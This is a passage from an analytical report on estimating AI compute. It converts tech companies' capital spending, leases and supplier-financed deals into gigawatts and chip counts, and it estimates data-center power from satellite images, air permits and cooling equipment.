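The definitions differ slightly. Microsoft's figures include finance leases, for instance, while Amazon's forecast covers only cash spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put hyperscaler capex at $156 billion for the first quarter, whereas Fitzgerald's totals imply about $133 billion for these four companies. Part of the difference is probably Oracle, which the table leaves out. In June Epoch AI projected $770 billion for all of 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Amazon and Alphabet have said they will spend considerably more next year, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone are likely to reach $1 trillion.

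Company forecasts are better than trend lines for the next few months, but they can still be wrong by 10% or so. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the quarter to September and spent $45.2 billion. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed this partly to other companies' delays in delivering capacity (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft then lowered its forecast for the year again, from $175 billion to $170 billion. The first reduction came from an accounting rule and the second from late deliveries, not from weakening demand, which Hood said still exceeded supply.

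### Converting dollars into gigawatts and chips

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About $26 billion of this pays for servers and the network that connects them. The other $12 billion is for construction, including land, the building, power equipment and cooling. The cost is lower per gigawatt of facility power, typically $30 billion.

A cost of $38 billion per gigawatt is the same as $38 per watt, so the full conversion is:

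H100e = AI capex ÷ $38 per watt ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

At about $38 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion buys 2.63 GW of IT power. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts, so that is enough to run about 1.26 million of them. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the total is roughly 3.2 million H100e, nearly twice what OpenAI had available at the end of 2025.

The model's figure for equipment, about $54,000 per GB200, seems reasonable compared with chip prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that a complete rack costs $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, which leaves $5,000 to $10,000 for storage, the switches between racks and other shared equipment.

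Microsoft's own figures also fit the model. The company said it added about a gigawatt of capacity in the quarter to June 2026, when its capex was $41 billion, and the model predicts 1.08 GW for that spending. But the match is only weak evidence that $38 billion per gigawatt is right. Microsoft didn't say whether it meant IT power or facility power, its gigawatt includes ordinary cloud computing, and some of the new sites were probably built partly with money from earlier quarters.

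### How much of the money is for AI

The example assumed that all $100 billion went on AI data centers. Companies don't publish the AI share of their capex, so estimators have to assume one, and the answer changes in direct proportion:

| AI share of $100 billion | IT power | H100e, if all GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 GW | 3.2 million |
| 70% | 1.8 GW | 2.2 million |
| 60% | 1.6 GW | 1.9 million |

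If the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is taken as $730 billion, 60% to 70% of it would buy 14 million to 16 million H100e. By comparison, suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025.

Assuming that AI makes up the same share of every company's capex is crude. Amazon also spends heavily on warehouses and delivery. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter. For AI to make up 60% of Amazon's capex, more than nine-tenths of AWS's spending would have to be for AI, which seems too high for a business that also rents out ordinary servers and storage. Alphabet's share is probably much higher, because its executives said the "vast majority" of its capex went on technical infrastructure to support AI.

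Spending on ordinary processors makes it harder to estimate the share of capex that goes to AI chips. Microsoft reports how much it spends on "short-lived assets", mainly servers, but this figure combines AI chips with the general-purpose processors (CPUs) used for other computing. AI agents also need many CPUs, since they spend part of their time running programs and searching files. A company's AI spending could therefore grow faster than its number of AI chips.

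Estimates of computing capacity also depend on how spending is split between equipment and buildings. Epoch AI's model assumes that equipment makes up 68% of the cost. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking and 35% on data centers. In July it had planned on about 60% for servers, according to S&P Global (2026). Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, reported that Microsoft's split shifted quickly, with short-lived assets rising from half of capital spending to about three quarters in a year.

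When equipment's share of a company's capex is far from 68%, it is better to divide only the equipment spending by $26 billion per gigawatt. Three quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion capex, or $33.9 billion, went on equipment, enough for 1.3 GW if all of it went on AI servers. With the previous year's split, the same capex would have equipped less than 0.9 GW. Dividing total capex by $38 billion per gigawatt gives 1.2 GW in both cases.

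### Money spent before the capacity exists

A data center takes a year or more to build. The owner pays for land, concrete and power equipment long before any chip is running, and buys servers last. Hood told analysts in July that Microsoft can wait until late in the process to buy the most expensive components, and can slow those purchases if demand changes. Spending on servers is therefore a fairly good guide to capacity in the next few months, while spending on buildings indicates where servers could go later.

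The lag causes a large error when spending is growing fast. The four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $172 billion in the second, and $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If all the capacity that opened in the third quarter of 2026 had been paid for one quarter earlier, an estimate based on that quarter's capex would be 22% too high. With a one-year lag, it would be 84% too high. The true error should lie between these, because the lag is short for equipment and long for construction.

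Even after servers arrive, they may sit unused until there is space and power for them. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft had for several years been short of space and power for its chips, not of the chips themselves. Over the year to June 2026, Microsoft nearly halved the time it took to put newly arrived AI chips into use in its largest regions. An estimator who kept using the old lag would assume that some of those chips entered service later than they did.

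A year's capex pays only for the equipment a company adds that year. To estimate the company's total computing capacity, estimators must convert several years of spending into capacity, based on the chips on sale in each year, then add up the results and subtract retired equipment. Depreciation schedules are only a rough guide to when companies retire equipment. Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years, but it could run them longer or replace them sooner.

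### Prices and chips designed in-house

Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt for every data center, whatever chips it contains and whenever it opened. Using a single figure is defensible because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. Newer chips cost more, but they also use more power. Their speed has risen much faster than either, so a given sum buys a similar amount of power each year but more compute. If the $100 billion data center were filled with H100s, it would provide only 1.8 million H100e instead of 3.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

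Prices don't always follow the trend. Microsoft said that more expensive components had raised its capex in 2026, and memory was one of the main causes. If equipment cost 20% more than in Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt would cost $43.2 billion and $100 billion would buy 2.8 million H100e, 12% fewer. Some of the record growth in capex therefore comes from higher component prices, but the companies haven't said how much.

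For companies that design their own chips, the error goes the other way. Google gets almost three times as much compute per dollar from TPUv7s as from GB200s, mostly because it avoids Nvidia's profit margin. At Nvidia's prices, chips account for around $18 billion of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt. If a TPU did as much work per watt as a GB200 at a third of the price, a gigawatt would cost about $26 billion, and Google would get nearly 50% more compute per dollar overall. This is only an illustration, because the two chips differ in efficiency and Google also buys Nvidia chips.

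Microsoft, a more recent example, said in July that its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in the rest of its fleet. Both companies record the cost of their chip designers mostly as a research expense, so it doesn't appear in capex.

Google sells some of its TPUs to other companies. Chips that it intends to sell count as inventory, not capex, and Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Capex is therefore a slightly better basis for estimating the TPUs that Google keeps than Broadcom's revenue, which includes the chips intended for sale.

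### Owners and renters

Capex is most useful for estimating hyperscalers' computing capacity because they own most of the chips they use or rent out. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips, which appear as capex in the cloud company's accounts and as a running cost in the developer's. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed a commitment to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033. Any servers Microsoft buys to fulfill that contract are included in Microsoft's capex but would barely be reflected in Anthropic's.

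An estimator also can't simply assign a share of the owner's capex to its best-known tenants. Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier AI developers. Much of that revenue comes from office software, which needs far less equipment per dollar than training a model does. The developers' share of Microsoft's AI chips is therefore probably much higher than 10%, but the accounts don't show how much higher.

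Growth in capex can also be a misleading guide to growth in a single developer's compute. Hyperscalers' capex rose about 70% in 2025, which, with the usual 30% improvement in chips, would suggest that they bought 2.2 times as much compute as the year before. OpenAI's available compute grew roughly fourfold over the same year because it rented a larger share of what the cloud companies had. Total capex still limits how long a developer can keep growing at that rate, since OpenAI and Anthropic can't rent more chips than the owners have installed.

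Even for Meta, which owns most of its chips, capital spending is becoming a less complete measure of the computing power it can use. Meta began renting large amounts of capacity from other companies in late 2025, and outside investors finance some of its new data centers.

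## Leases, off-balance-sheet financing and circular deals

AI companies increasingly get computing capacity without buying it. Some lease their buildings. Some rent a whole site, or the chips inside it, from outside investors. Others take money or guarantees from their chip suppliers. As a result, some capacity is missing from its user's accounts, and some appears in several companies' accounts at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the US Federal Reserve counted $3 trillion of AI commitments that seven companies did not record as debt on their balance sheets.

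### Leases that have not started

Under US accounting rules, a lease enters the tenant's balance sheet when the landlord hands over the asset, not when the tenant signs. If Microsoft signs a lease in 2026 for a building that opens in 2029, the payments appear only in a footnote until 2029, as part of a total for leases that have "not yet commenced". Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together now have about $1.3 trillion in such leases, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026).

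The footnotes are in the quarterly and annual reports (forms 10-Q and 10-K) that listed US companies file with the securities regulator. Microsoft puts its total just below the table of lease payments, Meta puts it in the note on commitments, and Oracle uses the phrase "additional lease commitments". The earnings release may omit the total. Oracle disclosed its $248 billion of lease commitments a day after its earnings release and analyst call (Bryant, 2025, *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*). The total had grown by almost $150 billion in three months.

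In its annual report, Microsoft (2026) disclosed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of June 2026, mostly for data centers. They start between then and fiscal 2033 and run for 1 to 20 years, and some depend on conditions that had yet to be met. The $329.1 billion is the undiscounted total of future payments. The same total for leases already on the balance sheet is $114.4 billion, so the unstarted leases are nearly three times as large. The balance sheet itself shows a lease liability of $88.5 billion because it records the present value of the payments.

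Microsoft can't yet use any of the capacity covered by the $329.1 billion, and the amount of capacity is hard to estimate. Discounted at the rate on Microsoft's existing finance leases, the payments have a present value of roughly $244 billion. That would pay for about 20 GW if the leases covered only buildings, at Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt, or about 6 GW if they also covered chips and servers, at $38 billion per gigawatt. Both capacity figures are probably too high because they ignore the landlords' profit.

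A better measure of new capacity in a company's accounts is the value of "right-of-use assets" obtained during the year, which covers leases that have started. Microsoft obtained $24.6 billion of these assets through finance leases and $4.6 billion through operating leases in the year to June 2026. Its capex already includes the finance leases, so an estimator who starts from capex needs to add only the $4.6 billion.

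Meta's capex needs a larger correction because it counts finance leases only as the principal is repaid (Meta, 2026). A $10 billion finance lease would add $10 billion to Microsoft's capex on the day it started, but would be added to Meta's gradually over the life of the lease. To make the two companies' figures comparable, an estimator would need to subtract the principal payments from Meta's capex and add the full value of the finance leases that started that year.

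Microsoft's capex will become less complete now that the company assumes longer lives for its buildings. techstock01, in *Microsoft*, estimates that this change lowers the 2026 capex forecast by about $15 billion, from $190 billion to $175 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a computing power estimate based on the forecast would fall by 0.4 GW even if Microsoft's building plans stayed the same.

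Leases that haven't started are still useful for forecasting. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its filing for March, shows $182.9 billion of them. The total reached $279 billion by the end of June, and in July Meta signed another $68 billion of data-center leases that should start in 2027 and 2028, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. The July leases can't account for any compute Meta had in 2026, but they are good evidence that it will have more in 2028.

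A contract for rented computing generally counts as a lease if it gives the customer control of particular servers. If the cloud company can choose which machines to use, the customer is buying a service and reports the payments under other contractual commitments. Meta had $237.7 billion of these commitments in March, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and other infrastructure, and Arkolith gives a figure of $349.3 billion for June. An estimator who reads only the lease footnote would miss much of the compute Meta is renting.

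### Who owns, borrows and pays for Hyperion

The best-known example of a special-purpose vehicle is the joint venture that Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up in October 2025 to build Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Its budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but not the servers, which Meta presumably buys itself.

| Role | Who has it | Where it appears |
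|---|---|---|
| Owner | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta's accounts show its stake as an investment |
| Borrower | A company set up by Blue Owl's funds | The vehicle's accounts and rating reports |
| Tenant | Meta, on four-year leases that it can extend | A footnote until the leases start, then Meta's balance sheet |
| Guarantor | Meta, for the first 16 years of operation | The notes to Meta's accounts |
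| Buyer of servers | Presumably Meta | Meta's capex |

If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, the guarantee may require Meta to make up the difference. This protects the bondholders, who would otherwise depend on Meta renewing a short lease. S&P rated the bonds A+, and they paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt, according to a news report reposted by invest24. Meta's share of the construction funding is almost $6 billion.

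The four-year term also makes the lease look small. A building that rents for $1.5 billion a year would add $6 billion to the footnote on a four-year lease and $30 billion on a 20-year lease, although it can hold the same number of chips. Comparing total lease payments across companies therefore requires knowing how long the leases last.

Meta's capex for Hyperion probably includes the servers but little of the building. If Meta equips 2 GW there at $26 billion per gigawatt, it will spend $52 billion. An estimator who divides this by $38 billion per gigawatt, the cost of a complete data center, gets 1.4 GW, which is about a third too low. The estimator should divide by $26 billion, assign the site to Meta as its user, and leave out the joint venture's $27 billion to avoid counting the site twice.

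Elon Musk's xAI pursued a similar structure for a $20 billion fundraising, but its vehicle owns the chips and xAI rents them. This leaves a larger gap in xAI's accounts than leasing only a building would, because chips and servers cost about twice as much as the building. An estimate that counted only the chips xAI had bought would miss all the chips the vehicle owns.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is using the method on a larger scale. On December 4, 2026, it filed the final terms of a lease for up to $51.3 billion of AI chips from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. According to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of each batch before the lessor buys it, and the other 85% in equal installments over 19 quarters, with interest of about 8.28% a year.

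If the lessor bought everything at once, SpaceX would pay about $20 billion in rent in the first year. At $26 billion per gigawatt, that would suggest 0.8 GW of equipment, but the full $51.3 billion would buy about 2 GW. The estimate should start from the cost of the chips the lessor has bought, not from the rent. Even then, SpaceX may not use all its chips itself, since it also rents capacity to Anthropic.

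Loan documents can show who uses the chips and how much they cost. CoreWeave reports an $8.5 billion loan facility secured on the equipment it uses to serve Meta, which identifies a tenant in a way that chip sales and satellite images can't. It also reports a $2.6 billion facility that covers 70% of the cost of the chips, which implies that the chips behind that loan cost about $3.7 billion.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

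In a circular deal, a supplier gives a customer money or a guarantee, and the customer uses it to buy or rent the supplier's products. In the largest example, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025 for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems.

The money would have gone from Nvidia to OpenAI in return for shares, from OpenAI to cloud companies as rent, and from the cloud companies back to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia would have invested $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt, more than half of the roughly $18 billion it would have received for a gigawatt's chips.

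A letter of intent usually doesn't bind either side, and this one didn't last. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in February 2026 that the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Nvidia instead took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). At $2 an hour, $30 billion would rent 1.7 million H100e for a year, about as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 10 GW therefore doesn't belong on a list of firm capacity, but OpenAI may not use fewer Nvidia chips, since it is an early customer for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation.

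In July 2026, The News International covered a reported plan for Nvidia to guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center. Under a guarantee, Nvidia pays only if OpenAI stops paying. The landlord can borrow more cheaply because its lenders rely on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's. The $250 billion would cap Nvidia's possible losses over many years, so dividing it by the cost of a gigawatt would not give a valid estimate of the data center's capacity.

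In October 2025, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of AI chips over several years, starting with 1 GW in the second half of 2026. In return for buying the chips, OpenAI received warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI can use them in stages as it takes more chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last being $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion.

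The warrants work like a discount that depends on AMD's share price. US accounting rules generally require a supplier that gives shares to a customer to subtract their value, measured when they were granted, from its sales. AMD's reported revenue per chip will therefore be lower than the invoice price, so dividing revenue by the invoice price would undercount AMD's chips.

Until April 2032, Nvidia must pay for cloud capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else, under a $6.3 billion order that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025. CoreWeave borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's commitment reassures the lenders. If CoreWeave sells the capacity, Nvidia pays nothing and other customers use the chips. The $6.3 billion therefore doesn't represent demand for chips beyond those in CoreWeave's fleet. If Nvidia did start paying, CoreWeave's revenue would include money for machines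 that no outside customer wanted, and comparing its revenue with its fleet would overstate how much the chips were used.

Large chip users make similar promises. Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider can sell to others. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet was guaranteeing $48 billion of other companies' data-center rent, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays and takes over the space, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Until then, the capacity belongs in the tenant's total, not Alphabet's.

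| Deal | Original terms | What happened | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Letter of intent: up to $100 billion, at least 10 GW | Replaced by a $30 billion stake | Chips in use, not the 10 GW |
| Nvidia guarantee for OpenAI | Up to $250 billion | Reported in July 2026 | Nothing until there is a lease and a site |
| AMD and OpenAI | 6 GW, with warrants for 160 million shares | Signed in October 2025 | Each gigawatt as AMD delivers it |
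| Nvidia and CoreWeave | $6.3 billion order for unsold capacity | Signed in September 2025 | CoreWeave's chips, once |
| Apollo's lessor and SpaceX | Up to $51.3 billion of chips | Final terms filed in December 2026 | Each batch as the lessor buys it |

Terms can change between a commitment letter and a final contract. Cape Fear Advisors note that the SpaceX letter of October 2026 mentioned only quarterly rent, and that the 15% initial payment appeared in the final lease. Other financings were still incomplete in December. For example, a $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore in Indonesia depended on an Nvidia promise to buy unsold capacity, and the terms of that promise were unfinished.

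### One gigawatt in three sets of figures

Cloud companies usually report their backlog in filings as "remaining performance obligations". Microsoft had $684 billion at the end of June 2026 and expected to earn about 30% of it within a year. This total includes office software and ordinary cloud services as well as AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog, or about $280 billion. An analyst also gives the 45% figure in a question in Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

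OpenAI's 2025 contract with Oracle shows how one gigawatt can become several. Press reports put it at $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, which is $67 billion per gigawatt. Suppose Oracle fills one of those gigawatts with Nvidia GB200s. It needs about 478,000 of them, which cost around $18 billion. OpenAI announces the gigawatt, Oracle adds the contract to its backlog, and Nvidia adds the chips to its orders. A careless estimator might convert all three:

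| Where it appears | Reported amount | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | 1 GW | None | 1.0 GW |
| Oracle's backlog | $67 billion | Divide by $38 billion per GW | 1.8 GW |
| Nvidia's orders | $18 billion | Divide by $18 billion per GW | 1.0 GW |
| Total | | | 3.8 GW |

The true total is 1 GW, or about 1.2 million H100e if it is all IT power. The estimator mistakenly added up three records of the same capacity and divided five years of rent by the cost of construction. The division is wrong because rent covers electricity, staff, interest and profit as well as the equipment. If Oracle leases the building from a developer, the lease footnote is a fourth record of the same capacity and the developer's announcement is a fifth.

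Estimators can avoid counting the same capacity twice by keeping a list of sites instead of deals, with each announcement, contract and order recorded under the site it concerns. They take the site's capacity from one of these sources, preferably the permit or the operator's own figure, and use the others to help establish who will use the site, when it opens and how firm the plan is. If an order doesn't name a site, they leave it out of the total or treat it as a possible supply for sites already on the list.

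Oracle's capex doesn't include all the chips in its data centers because customers supply some of them. Oracle (2026) said that for most of the equipment behind its recent large AI contracts, customers either pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. Its backlog was $553 billion in early 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

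One developer's announcements can also overlap. OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom originally added up to 26 GW of chips, compared with the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025. The chips will go into data centers that OpenAI announced separately with Oracle and others, so adding the two sets of deals together counts much of the power twice. The firm commitments are also much smaller than 26 GW, because they exclude Nvidia's 10 GW and all but 1.3 GW of Broadcom's.

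The other party's building record also helps show how firm a commitment is. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the AI developers' largest commitments with the annual revenue of the companies that are to fulfill them. The commitments were 9.9 times annual revenue for Oracle, 2,057 times for the energy developer SB Energy and 3,133 times for the cloud company Nscale. Oracle has a large business and a record of delivery, whereas the other two have to raise nearly all the money from outside.

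Oracle (2026) reported delivering 850 MW of data-center capacity in the quarter to August 2026. If its whole $553 billion backlog were on the same terms as the OpenAI contract, it would represent about 8 GW, or roughly two and a half years of deliveries at that pace. The backlog is therefore large but not obviously impossible to fulfill. Satellite images can show whether individual sites are on schedule.

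### Supplier finance or inflated demand

Suppliers of expensive equipment have long helped customers pay for it. Nvidia's defenders can argue that the company knows the market better than a bank does, and that a customer with more orders than it has computing power to fill is a good risk. The sums invested so far are also small compared with the whole market. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI is about 4% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capex in 2026, and those four pay for most of their chips from their own profits.

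Critics worry that suppliers are paying for part of the demand they report. Around 2000, telecommunications suppliers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new network companies, then lost both the loans and the sales when those companies failed. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report described a similar risk. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers use as collateral, and often buy shares in the same customers. A downturn could therefore cost them far more than the debts shown on their balance sheets, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Debt issued for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

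OpenAI's revenue gives some support to each side. In October the Financial Times reported that it was approaching $50 billion a year. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 2.9 million H100e, well above the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though OpenAI has other costs. But 10 GW at the Oracle contract's price would cost $133 billion a year. OpenAI could pay for its 2025 fleet without help from suppliers, but it needs either very fast growth or a lot of outside money to pay for the announced capacity.

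The dispute over whether circular deals inflate demand matters little for estimates of how much compute exists today, because a chip that Nvidia has delivered can do the same calculations whoever paid for it. It matters much more for forecasts. If circular deals are ordinary supplier finance, firm orders are a fairly good guide to future capacity, after allowing for construction delays. If the deals have inflated demand, some orders will disappear when a customer or its lenders run short of money, and estimators should give little weight to capacity that depends on a guarantee or a future share sale.

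A failure would also move existing chips between developers. If a developer couldn't pay its rent, the cloud company would probably look for another tenant, so the world's total computing power would stay the same while the developer's share fell. Rental prices would probably fall too. The remaining developers could rent more chips for the same money, and an estimate of their computing power still based on $2 an hour would be too low.

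## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Contracts and accounts show what companies have agreed to build or pay for. To check what exists, estimators can look at the data centers themselves. A building full of AI chips needs a large power supply, backup generators and cooling equipment, and most of this is outdoors. Estimators measure the cooling equipment in satellite images, work out how much power the computers inside could draw, and convert that power into a number of chips. They check the result against permits and company statements, which sometimes give a more exact figure.

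Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public description of this procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to read the images. It was written by a trained imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's dataset, so the two guides are not fully independent.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns about new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, it first heard about Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. It also finds sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, its researchers came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

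When a news report names only a county, Google Earth and free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites can narrow the search. Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers a square ten meters across, too coarse to show equipment, but new images arrive often, and cleared land and large roofs are easy to see. In Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI spotted a large area of freshly cleared land and zoomed in. The buildings there looked like an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed the find.

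From above, a warehouse can have the same size and the same flat, pale roof as a data center. Telling them apart takes images with pixels of about 50 centimeters or less. Estimators look for three kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units | Boxes with round fans on top, beside the building or on its roof | Calculating IT power |
| Backup generators | Rows of long, narrow boxes without fans | Rough check on facility power |
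| Substation | Gray slab with transformers and cables | Limit on power from the grid |

A large building with nothing but trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Counting the small fans on some cooling units takes even sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. Clouds can hide a site for long periods. Equipment also looks different from country to country. In the United Arab Emirates, for instance, some substations are indoors because of the heat.

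Satellite images are a poor way to find data centers without other clues, but they work much better once a news report or permit has given an approximate location.

### What permits and other filings reveal

No government keeps a database of data centers, as Cleanview's *Data centers in Nebraska* points out. Cleanview, a company that tracks data-center and energy projects, starts each entry in its own database with a public document such as an air permit, a building permit or a rezoning.

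In the United States, data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit lists the generators and their size. The application often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name, although that name may not reveal which company is behind the data center. For example, Google filed the papers for its data center in Omaha, Nebraska, as Westwood Solutions, LLC. Data Center Dynamics' *Google to build another data center in Omaha, Nebraska* linked that name to Google.

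The Omaha generators allow a rough estimate of the site's power. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 81 main generators at the first two buildings. At full load, their engines would burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW. Large diesel generators turn perhaps 35% to 40% of that into electricity, so they could supply 205 to 235 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the two buildings' IT power at 158 MW, or 190 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The generators could supply roughly 10% to 25% more than the buildings need, probably because Google installed some spares.

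Estimates based on generator capacity can also be much too low. Operators often install enough generators to cover a data center's peak power, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have far less backup capacity than that. Training can stop during a power cut and resume later, which may be why some operators don't pay for full backup.

A permit may also cover equipment that the owner hasn't bought. Google's 2023 construction permit for Omaha allowed 176 main generators, more than twice as many as Google had installed two years later. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed to allow another 76 generators and 24 cooling towers, in its notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*. If new buildings had as many of each as the existing ones, that would be enough generators for about two more buildings but enough cooling towers for more than three.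 The notice strongly suggests that Google plans to expand, but it is a poor guide to how much power Google will add.

Some sites burn gas to generate their own electricity, and the turbines need air permits too. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus in Texas for Oracle and OpenAI, has permits there for turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to Cleanview. That is less than a third of the power the campus can draw, because Crusoe planned to take most of it from the grid. Cleanview also reports that Crusoe applied to build a 933 MW gas plant for Goodnight, another Texas campus, which it is developing with Google. To estimate the total power of either campus, an estimator also needs to know how much it will get from the grid.

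Companies sometimes install more equipment than their permits allow. In 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists uses this case to argue that outsiders should compare permits with images.

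Texas building filings give expected completion dates for individual data halls. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has published lists of large new customers, many of them data centers. Epoch AI has also used a tax agreement for Goodnight. Such agreements typically set out what a company must build in return for lower taxes.

Statements by the local utility can be even more useful. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a marked-up satellite image of Colossus that gave the capacity of two substations as 8 MW and 150 MW. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the second, which suggests another 150 MW. This agrees with the utility's announcement that it would double the site's supply to 300 MW, but the announcement came months before the image, so the match is not much of a test. The size of the third substation's concrete slab would have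 revealed little without the utility's figure for the second. An existing substation can also be a clue. One already serves the former factory in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans a data center, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* predicts that the site will run on grid power.

### From cooling equipment to IT power

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. The cooling equipment must be able to remove this heat, so its size indicates how much power the computers can draw.

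Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on a few features that are visible from above. These are the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Separate models cover cooling towers, which evaporate water, and air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant. The rest is simple arithmetic:

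IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat given off by power supplies and lighting. It must be greater than 1 but less than the peak PUE, because PUE also counts the electricity that runs the cooling system. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, cooling typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the power that doesn't go to computers, which leaves 20% to 40% for electrical losses, lighting and other uses. That gives a cooling overhead of roughly 1.04 to 1.08 for a peak PUE of 1.2, and roughly 1.08 to 1.16 for a peak PUE of 1.4.

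Google's Omaha site is one of the few places where a permit gives the cooling capacity directly. Each building has seven cooling towers with two fans apiece, and each fan is 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI reports that its model puts the cooling capacity of one such building at 210.5 MW, and says this almost exactly matches the 144,480 gallons of water per minute in the permit. By an industry rule of thumb, every three gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

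144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 212 MW

But NDEE's figure of 144,480 gallons per minute covers 14 towers in two buildings. One building has half that flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW. If Epoch AI's 210.5 MW also covers two buildings, the model is within 1% of the permit. If it covers only one, the model is too high by a factor of two.

The first explanation is much more likely. Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 MW of IT power, and a building that size would not need 210 MW of cooling. Cleanview's *Omaha* gives a similar capacity for the first building, 87 MW.

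Dividing the corrected figure of 106 MW by a cooling overhead of 1.06 gives 100 MW, about a quarter more than Epoch AI's estimate of 79 MW. The difference may be spare cooling capacity, since operators want the chips to keep running when a cooling tower breaks down. Google has similar buildings with seven towers each in Council Bluffs, Iowa, which Epoch AI also puts at 79 MW. Water vapor was rising from five of the seven towers at two of these buildings, and Epoch AI inferred in *Google Council Bluffs (East)* that they were running close to full capacity.

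### From IT power to chips

Once the IT power is known, estimators divide it by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For an Nvidia GB200 the three numbers in the brackets multiply to about 2,090 watts.

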